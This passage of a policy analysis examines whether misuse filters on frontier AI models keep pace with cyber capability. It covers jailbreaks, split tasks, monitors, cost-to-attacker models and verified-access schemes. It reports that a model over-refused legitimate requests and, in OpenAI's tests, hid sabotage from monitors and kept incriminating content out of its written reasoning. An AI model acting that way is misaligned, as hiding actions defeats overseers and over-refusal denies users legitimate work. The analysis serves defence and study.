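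The table applies the formula to several lags. The first two doubling times are AISI's estimates, and the third is a hypothetical faster trend.

| Lag of open-weight models | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 5.0 times |
| 10 months | 2.4 times | 4.4 times | 10.1 times |

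With a doubling time of 4.7 months, cutting the lag from ten months to four reduces the lead from a factor of 4.4 to 1.8, as the critics would expect. But if the lag fell only to seven months and the doubling time shortened to three, the lead would rise to a factor of 5.0, so the filter would protect a larger advantage for a shorter time.

These figures compare task lengths, and a task twice as long isn't necessarily twice as harmful. The formula also assumes that open-weight models follow the same curve as closed ones with a constant delay. They could stop following it if their developers ran short of computing power or decided not to publish their strongest models.

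Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. The developer of a closed model can repair its filter, ban users or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can do none of this, and anyone with a copy can often train away its refusals. The model's skills stay public even if the company's later models have better safeguards.

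### How OpenAI's threat model changed

A developer's threat model describes who might misuse its system, how, and which harms matter most. OpenAI's threat model changed noticeably between July and September 2026. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that it was "comparatively less concerned with individual task specific jailbreaks", because a useful attack takes many turns. It also thought criminal groups and mid-tier states lacked the skills, staff or money for the worst attacks it considered, and that the new models did not necessarily remove those obstacles.

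On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

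In its September threat model for Astra, OpenAI kept much the same worst cases, including a self-spreading attack on widely used software and a major intrusion into financial systems. But it now assesses risk across whole operations and campaigns. It acknowledges that a user can combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. It lists reusable jailbreaks, fragmented workflows, repeated attempts, trusted accounts that someone has taken over, and "activity that becomes harmful in combination".

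OpenAI still gives priority to jailbreaks that work on many tasks, but it now also considers a failure limited to one task if that failure enables an important step towards severe harm. OpenAI's own tests suggest that a jailbreak for a single task can be a serious problem. In those tests, the model Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack from them in 29 hours, then took 12 more to adapt it to the official release with all its protections. Experts supervised the work but gave the model no ideas.

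The change was partly a shift in emphasis, because GPT-5.6 already had automated systems that searched for unsafe patterns across conversations. OpenAI ties its new safeguards to the jump in capability, but it had also learned from the Hugging Face incident and from AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6. The new threat model shows that OpenAI, which knows its own system in detail, now takes decomposition more seriously, but it doesn't show how often decomposition works.

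### How capability can help the filter

Developers can also use stronger models for defence, which gives them an advantage over attackers. A developer can use its best model without restrictions to detect misuse, while an attacker has to use a weaker model or get past the filter on a strong one.

Some of the evidence on tracking supports this. In Brown and colleagues' tests, seeing a user's earlier requests helped a large monitor much more than a small one. Astra also did significantly better than earlier models on OpenAI's tests on self-harm and violence, which use conversations where usually no single message reveals a harmful purpose but the whole conversation can. A monitor needs the same ability to recognise a split task, although cyber requests may be harder to judge because an honest user could have sent the same ones.

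OpenAI's working filter has not clearly benefited from growing capability yet, because its reasoning monitor has stayed at about the same level since GPT-5.5. Cost may be part of the reason, since a monitor has to read a lot of ordinary traffic. For Astra, OpenAI gave its monitors more context only for users it considers high risk. This limits the cost but may miss an attacker whose account still looks harmless.

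The evidence that newer models resist jailbreaks better is stronger, but greater capability may not be the cause. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak test, GPT-5.5 refused 57.0% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, a difference small enough to be chance. The refusal rate rose much more with Astra, for which OpenAI had introduced new training methods. GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in the new family, refused 87.5%, more than the larger GPT-6 Sol, which refused 79.8%.

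The training seems to have made most of the difference to resistance. Capability alone would not explain why Luna did better than Sol, or why GPT-5.6 Sol did not improve more on GPT-5.5. OpenAI adds that some of Luna's high scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests as well. The effect of training is fairly good news for defenders, because developers can train cheap models this way too. But they will have to work on resistance for each new model, since it won't improve automatically.

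A long operation also gives a monitor more to examine, because the agent's record of commands and targets grows as it runs. If a monitor had a 10% chance of recognising and stopping an attack in each hour, an attack as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run in AISI's test would finish only about 1% of the time, so even a mediocre monitor would be a strong defence against attacks of that length.

The same calculation shows that an unchanged monitor can stop fewer attacks as models become more capable, because faster attacks leave less time to catch them. GPT-6.2 Astra needed only 15.4 hours for the same network, and an attack of that length would finish about 20% of the time. Halving the running time again would raise the figure to about 44%.

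The record of a run also has to be available to the monitor. OpenAI runs a separate monitor that follows Astra's tool use to catch actions the user did not ask for. It works alongside the agent without holding up each step, so harm can occur before it intervenes. In one of OpenAI's APIs, some requests have no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can't connect them into a complete run. A monitor for misuse would have the same problem if an attacker chose that API.

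The model's written reasoning, which is part of the record, may also become less informative. OpenAI found that Astra controls the wording of its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade monitoring in tests, Astra could sometimes hide sabotage from OpenAI's internal monitors. These tests concerned misconduct by the model itself, but an attacker who had already jailbroken a model might be able to give it similar instructions. The monitor would then have to rely more on the model's actions than on what it wrote about its plans.

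### What a direct test would require

The evidence that filters erode and the evidence that they are keeping up are both indirect, because none of these comparisons keeps the filter the same while changing the model behind it. AISI's network test removed the cyber safeguards, so it measured capability alone. OpenAI's comparisons of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol changed the model, its refusal training and parts of the surrounding system together. If attackers get less from Astra than from Sol, the better safeguards may have outweighed the effect of greater capability.

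A direct test would apply one filter, with the same policy and thresholds, to several models of increasing capability. Attackers with equal skill and budgets would try to complete the same harmful tasks with each model, some using jailbreaks and some splitting the tasks up. The tester would record how often the filter blocked each group and how much of the work they finished. If the filter blocked the same share of requests for every model but attackers finished more with the stronger ones, that would be erosion in the critics' sense. To account for open-weight models, the tester would also have to give the tasks to the best unfiltered model available and subtract what it could do alone.

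Only part of a modern filter can stay the same in such a test. Classifiers that read text can move from one model to another, but activation classifiers need retraining for each model, and refusal training is part of the model itself. OpenAI came fairly close to the conditions for this test in September, when it released GPT-6 Sol with the same safeguards it had described for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the jailbreak scores it published for the two models measure only the models' refusals, not the surrounding filter.

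## What a higher cost to attackers buys, and when to verify users instead

A breakable filter can still deter an attacker if breaking it would cost him more than he would gain. We can judge the complaint that filters only make misuse harder by comparing that cost with the gain and considering what else the attacker could do.

### What an attack costs

An attacker who wants to use a filtered model first has to find or buy a bypass. He can spread this cost, *F*, over the *n* attacks he carries out before the developer repairs the filter. Each attack also has a running cost, *c*, for the model's fees and the work of getting the bypass to function. With probability *p*, someone catches him and he loses something worth *L*, such as an account, unfinished work or his freedom. Each attack therefore costs him:

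*F*/*n* + *c* + *p* × *L*

The filter keeps the attacker off the model if this sum exceeds either the value of the attack or the cost of carrying it out with the next-best tool. He gives up the attack only if no tool makes it worth the cost. If another tool does, he uses that one and the victim is still attacked.

Suppose finding a bypass takes an expert 40 hours at $200 an hour. The bypass costs $8,000 if he uses it once, but only $80 per attack if he uses it a hundred times. If he attacks once a day and the developer repairs the filter after five days, he gets five attacks at $1,600 each. If the repair took 100 days, the bypass would have to take 800 hours to find for each attack to cost as much. Repairing the filter twenty times faster therefore raises the cost per attack as much as making it twenty times harder to break, and is probably easier.

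This assumes that the repair forces the attacker to start over. If a small change to the old bypass gets past the new filter, the next bypass may cost him $400 instead of $8,000. The developer also has to learn that the bypass exists, and someone who can sell it to criminals has little financial reason to report it to a programme that pays nothing, such as Anthropic's for Fable 5.

### Measuring the cost in time

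Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a fuller model in which attackers pay in time. A red team works through a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many hours of evasion each number of answers takes. Experts then estimate how long real attackers would persist. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day and needs *E*(*r*) days to evade the safeguards for *r* requests, the model links his chances of success with and without safeguards:

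*p*(with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *p*(without safeguards, after *r*/*Q* days)

An attacker who persists makes the same progress, but later. Without safeguards, a task that needs 50 answers takes five days at ten answers a day. If every answer needs its own four-hour jailbreak, evasion adds 200 hours, or 25 working days, for a total of 30 days. If the attacker instead spends 40 hours finding a universal jailbreak, the total is ten days. If half of all attackers would persist for ten days but only a tenth would persist for 30, five times as many finish with the universal jailbreak.

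Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately. The developer adds a time penalty for each ban its red team would have received, based on how long other testers need to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Identity checks can therefore strengthen an ordinary filter even if everyone who passes them gets the same access.

In Clymer and colleagues' example simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard, and three months pass before the risk exceeds the developer's limit. A developer that responds within a month would be in time. But they call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and they designed it for novices whose attacks take weeks or months. Cyberattacks can be much faster. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's defended network took 15.4 hours, so an attacker with a lasting bypass could complete more than forty runs of that length in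 the month a developer might take to respond.

### A novice, a criminal group and a state

The table applies the money version of the model to three attackers, using invented figures. The novice spends 200 hours looking for a bypass and values his time at $20 an hour.

| | Novice | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of finding a bypass | $4,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Attacks before repair | 1 | 100 | 1 |
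| Bypass cost per attack | $4,000 | $80 | $8,000 |
| Running cost and expected loss | $70 | $270 | $170 |
| Total per attack | $4,070 | $350 | $8,170 |
| Cost with the next-best tool | $50 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Value of the attack | $500 | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |

The filter keeps the novice from using the model, but he can still buy a ready-made script for $50. If someone posts a working bypass online, the novice's cost of using the model falls to $70, and he would probably pay the extra $20 for a much more capable tool. Against novices, keeping bypasses from spreading matters more than how long an expert needs to find one.

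The criminal group gets past the filter easily because it can reuse the bypass. Even if the developer repairs the filter after two attacks, each attack costs the group $4,270, less than the $5,000 for a hired specialist. If the developer repairs it after one attack, the group hires the specialist and still goes ahead, because the attack is worth $20,000.

The state has the resources to discard a bypass after one use. For the model to cost the state more than its own staff, the filter would have to take about 250 hours of expert work to break each time. AISI's testers, who had inside information, often needed only hours to break GPT-5.6's filter. Developers' plans are also less specific about such attackers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that its members' frameworks mostly focus on low-skilled people and generally set no thresholds for use by highly skilled, well-funded groups.

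Mass attacks on weak targets are harder to deter than they appear in the table, because an $8,000 bypass costs an attacker with 10,000 victims only 80 cents per victim. The developer needs to make the attacker's costs rise with the number of victims, which it can do by blocking requests and banning accounts during the operation.

### What filters have done to real attackers

The best independent evidence on small-time criminals is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), which draws on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, covering more than 15 years. Criminals were very interested in generative AI, but it had not significantly lowered the skill barrier. Low-skilled users got little from coding assistants compared with ready-made scripts, and newcomers valued the company of other hackers as much as technical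 knowledge.

Hughes and colleagues also report encouraging signs that guardrails, along with limits in the criminal market itself, are helping to prevent new AI-related harms from growing. Most criminals who adopted AI used mainstream products instead of tools built for crime, so they had to deal with the developers' safeguards. But much of the novices' lack of interest is due to the scripts, which would still exist without the filters. The study leaves out organised crime and states, and it appeared before Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, so it provides little evidence about filters on the strongest models.

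Better-equipped criminals have got further. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the group's first case of an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. A zero-day exploit targets a flaw unknown to the software's maker. This one bypassed the second login check in a popular administration tool, though the attacker still needed a valid password. Criminal groups planned to use it on a large scale, and Google thinks its discovery may have stopped them.

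Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It does not believe the attackers used its own model, Gemini. The case shows that criminals could get this kind of help somewhere, but not whether they broke a filter, sent requests that a filter allowed, or used a model without one.

Criminals also work to get access to commercial models. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that they use intermediary services and automated registration to get anonymous premium access, and cycle through accounts to exploit free trials. According to TechAfrica News (2026), Google had found in February that exposed API keys, the codes that let software use a paid model, were supplying a black market. An underground service called Xanthorox claimed to have its own AI but relied on commercial models. There would be little demand for such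 services if open-weight models met all of these criminals' needs, so the trade suggests that filtered models still offer something extra. But the trade also makes a ban much easier for an attacker to recover from.

State-backed groups seem to have become better at getting help. In early 2025 they mostly failed to get past Gemini's guardrails, according to Google's *AI risk and resilience*. By November, Google had seen attackers pose as students in hacking competitions or as security researchers to get help that Gemini would otherwise have blocked. In May 2026 it reported that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits. A cover story takes almost no effort to invent, so when one works, the fixed cost in the model is close to zero.

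OpenAI's reports offer more evidence that attackers move between tools. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scams and influence campaigns as well as hacking. OpenAI found that attackers were using AI to speed up familiar methods and had gained no new offensive capability from its models. According to Anvilogic's *OpenAI Tracks Phish, Malware Tooling, And Low-Reach Influence Campaigns* (2025), the models refused openly malicious requests, but most attempted abuse fell into a grey zone that included dual-use code and translation.

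Many of the people OpenAI banned were already using several models, and one influence operation, probably Russian, returned after an earlier ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) again describes attackers using different models at different stages of their work. A block at one company may delay such attackers only briefly.

These reports cover attackers that companies caught on their own services, so they can't show how many others gave up or never tried. The companies also have an interest in reporting that their safeguards work. There is good evidence that filters stop crude requests and that determined attackers look for another route, but much weaker evidence on how long the search delays them.

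Developers can make switching harder by warning each other. In the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, the group's executive director describes a system its six member companies use to share information about threats. This could help against an attacker who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, but not against one who downloads an open-weight model.

### When to verify users

The cost model can help developers decide when a filter is enough. If a weaker or unfiltered model can do the same job, restricting the capability achieves little, whether through a filter or an identity check. If no cheap substitute exists and the attack is worth less than a bypass would cost, a filter may be enough. If the attack is worth far more than any bypass is likely to cost, the developer needs to verify users or withhold the capability.

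OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The program is now called Daybreak and has two main levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general-purpose model without the system-level filter that can block legitimate security work. Daybreak Red gives them models that OpenAI has trained for cybersecurity, which refuse less often.

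In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company reports how often its models complete advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or getting around a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

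Removing the external filter made almost no difference to these requests, because Sol's own training still led it to refuse them. Blue makes a large difference for more ordinary defensive work. In OpenAI's separate test of proof-of-concept exploits, Blue raised GPT-6 Astra's completion rate from a few per cent to about 90 per cent. A defender who only has to confirm a flaw may therefore need only Blue, while someone hired to carry out a realistic attack will usually need Red.

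OpenAI created the test to measure the drop in refusals, so it probably contains the kind of request that Sol refuses. The test also records whether a model responds, not whether its answer would work in an attack. The rise from 1.5% to 95.0% therefore reflects fewer refusals more than greater skill. On tests of skill, the specialised model did better than Sol on one benchmark for turning known flaws into exploits and on another for finding unknown flaws and judging their severity. It did worse than Sol on a third test, which also scores the quality of the written report. OpenAI believes this was because the model's reports were sometimes shorter. Sol also did best on a harder exploit test at its standard length.

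These results mean that verification can't simply replace the filter. Someone who jailbreaks the public version of Sol gets a model that matches or beats the restricted one on some tasks, without passing any identity check. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are even closer, since they share the same underlying model. In both cases, the identity check does little to prevent misuse if attackers can get past the public filter.

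### How attackers can get verified access

A trusted account is as useful to a criminal as a universal jailbreak that almost always works. He can get one by lying about himself, stealing someone else's or recruiting someone who has one. The Frontier Model Forum warns that applicants can fabricate credentials, that people change employers after approval, that legitimate organisations employ malicious insiders, and that checking applicants by hand is hard on a large scale.

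The problem grows as the scheme adds members. Suppose that one member in a thousand gives an attacker access each year, whether through theft, fraud or malice. A scheme with 100 members would have, on average, one such case every ten years, while a scheme with 10,000 would have ten a year. Noticing and closing those accounts quickly matters as much for the developer as repairing a bypass quickly.

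OpenAI controls access with identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal declarations. From September 2026 it also required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device, so that a thief who has only the password can't use the account. The hardware key doesn't stop an approved user from misusing the model, and it may not help if an attacker already controls the user's computer. API access is another possible gap, because a company's software can use an API key without a person logging in. If an approved company exposed its API key, a thief might get the company's permissions.

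Verification raises the expected loss for some attackers. A security consultant who misuses an account in her own name risks her career and prosecution, while an anonymous user risks little more than a subscription. But someone who uses a stolen account risks the owner's reputation instead of his own. Verification should therefore deter misuse by account owners more than misuse by thieves, and the developer still has to monitor what trusted users do.

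### Which defenders lose access

A stricter check excludes more attackers, but also more defenders who have little paperwork to show. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that small organisations may lack the staff and money to meet strict requirements. OpenAI does not approve applications automatically, and one of its criteria is how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. This criterion probably helps the maintainer of a popular program, but a clinic that wants to test its own booking system would have a weaker case. Daybreak Red requires separate approval, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

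Developers can reduce this problem without giving everyone the strongest model. When OpenAI's monitoring flags an account, the company may invite its owner to apply for trusted access. A small organisation could also hire a vetted consultant. People who never qualify still get some of the benefit. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs and reported them to Google, and a repair protects everyone who installs it. But nobody outside the clinic is likely to check its booking system for flaws.

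Expertise may not be enough to get foreign defenders access. OpenAI says it is taking further steps to restrict access in high-risk jurisdictions. This makes sense if attackers work there under state protection, since the threat of prosecution would not deter them. But honest defenders there face those attackers too, and the restrictions push them towards open-weight models.

### A restricted model for selected partners

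Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos 5, which it gave only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive work. With so few partners, a developer can check each one in detail and quickly notice unusual use. If the partners maintain widely used software, their repairs can protect many people who have no access. The drawback is that people outside the programme can't use the model to find and fix the flaws that matter to them, and have to wait for the partners to do it.

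The June suspension showed that partners in such schemes can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. The export controls led Anthropic to cut off even its American partners. On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations but was still working with officials to restore it to its other partners, including those abroad. A foreign hospital or bank that depended on the model for defence would have lost it.

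Restricted access also gives a few companies a lot of power over who can defend themselves well. Outside cybersecurity, Anthropic limited how much Fable 5 would help develop frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reports that the company did not agree to make these safeguards visible to users until it was criticised. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". A developer could weaken a rival's security tools in the same way, and the rival might blame the poor results on the model's ability.

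Visible blocks, published criteria and a right of appeal would make such abuse easier to detect. Anthropic wants regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, and a lasting, transparent process for government involvement in releases. Competition also helps, since a defender whom OpenAI turns away can apply to Anthropic. But companies that share information to make it harder for attackers to switch providers might all reject her if one of them wrongly labelled her a threat.

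### Delayed release and the defenders' head start

Developers can also hold back a model while defenders use it to find and repair flaws. The Frontier Model Forum describes a gradual version, in which a small, closely monitored group gets access first and the developer admits more people as it gains confidence in its controls. The delay helps only while attackers have nothing comparable. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months, so for most skills the advantage lasts roughly that long at most, and a rival's release could end it sooner.

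How much defenders gain in that time depends on how fast they can repair flaws. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 vulnerabilities in the core of one popular operating system, each of which could give an attacker more control of a computer. If the maintainers could repair 60 a month, they would still have 160 left after four months but none after seven, so the three extra months would make a large difference. If they could repair only 20 a month, most of the flaws would remain even after seven months, and money for maintainers would do more good than a longer delay.

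A repair also protects only those who install it. Attackers can study a published repair to find the flaw it fixes, and North Korea's APT45 already uses AI to analyse known flaws in bulk. A head start therefore helps a browser that updates itself within days much more than hospital equipment that nobody has updated for years.

OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly let defenders do more with their models than the public can, rather than giving defenders access earlier. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on the same day, and OpenAI announced GPT-5.6-Cyber a month after it released GPT-5.6 to the public. This keeps defenders ahead only while attackers can't get past the public model's filter. Delaying the public release doesn't rely on the filter, because attackers can't jailbreak a model they can't access, but it also denies the model to every honest user who wants it for something else.
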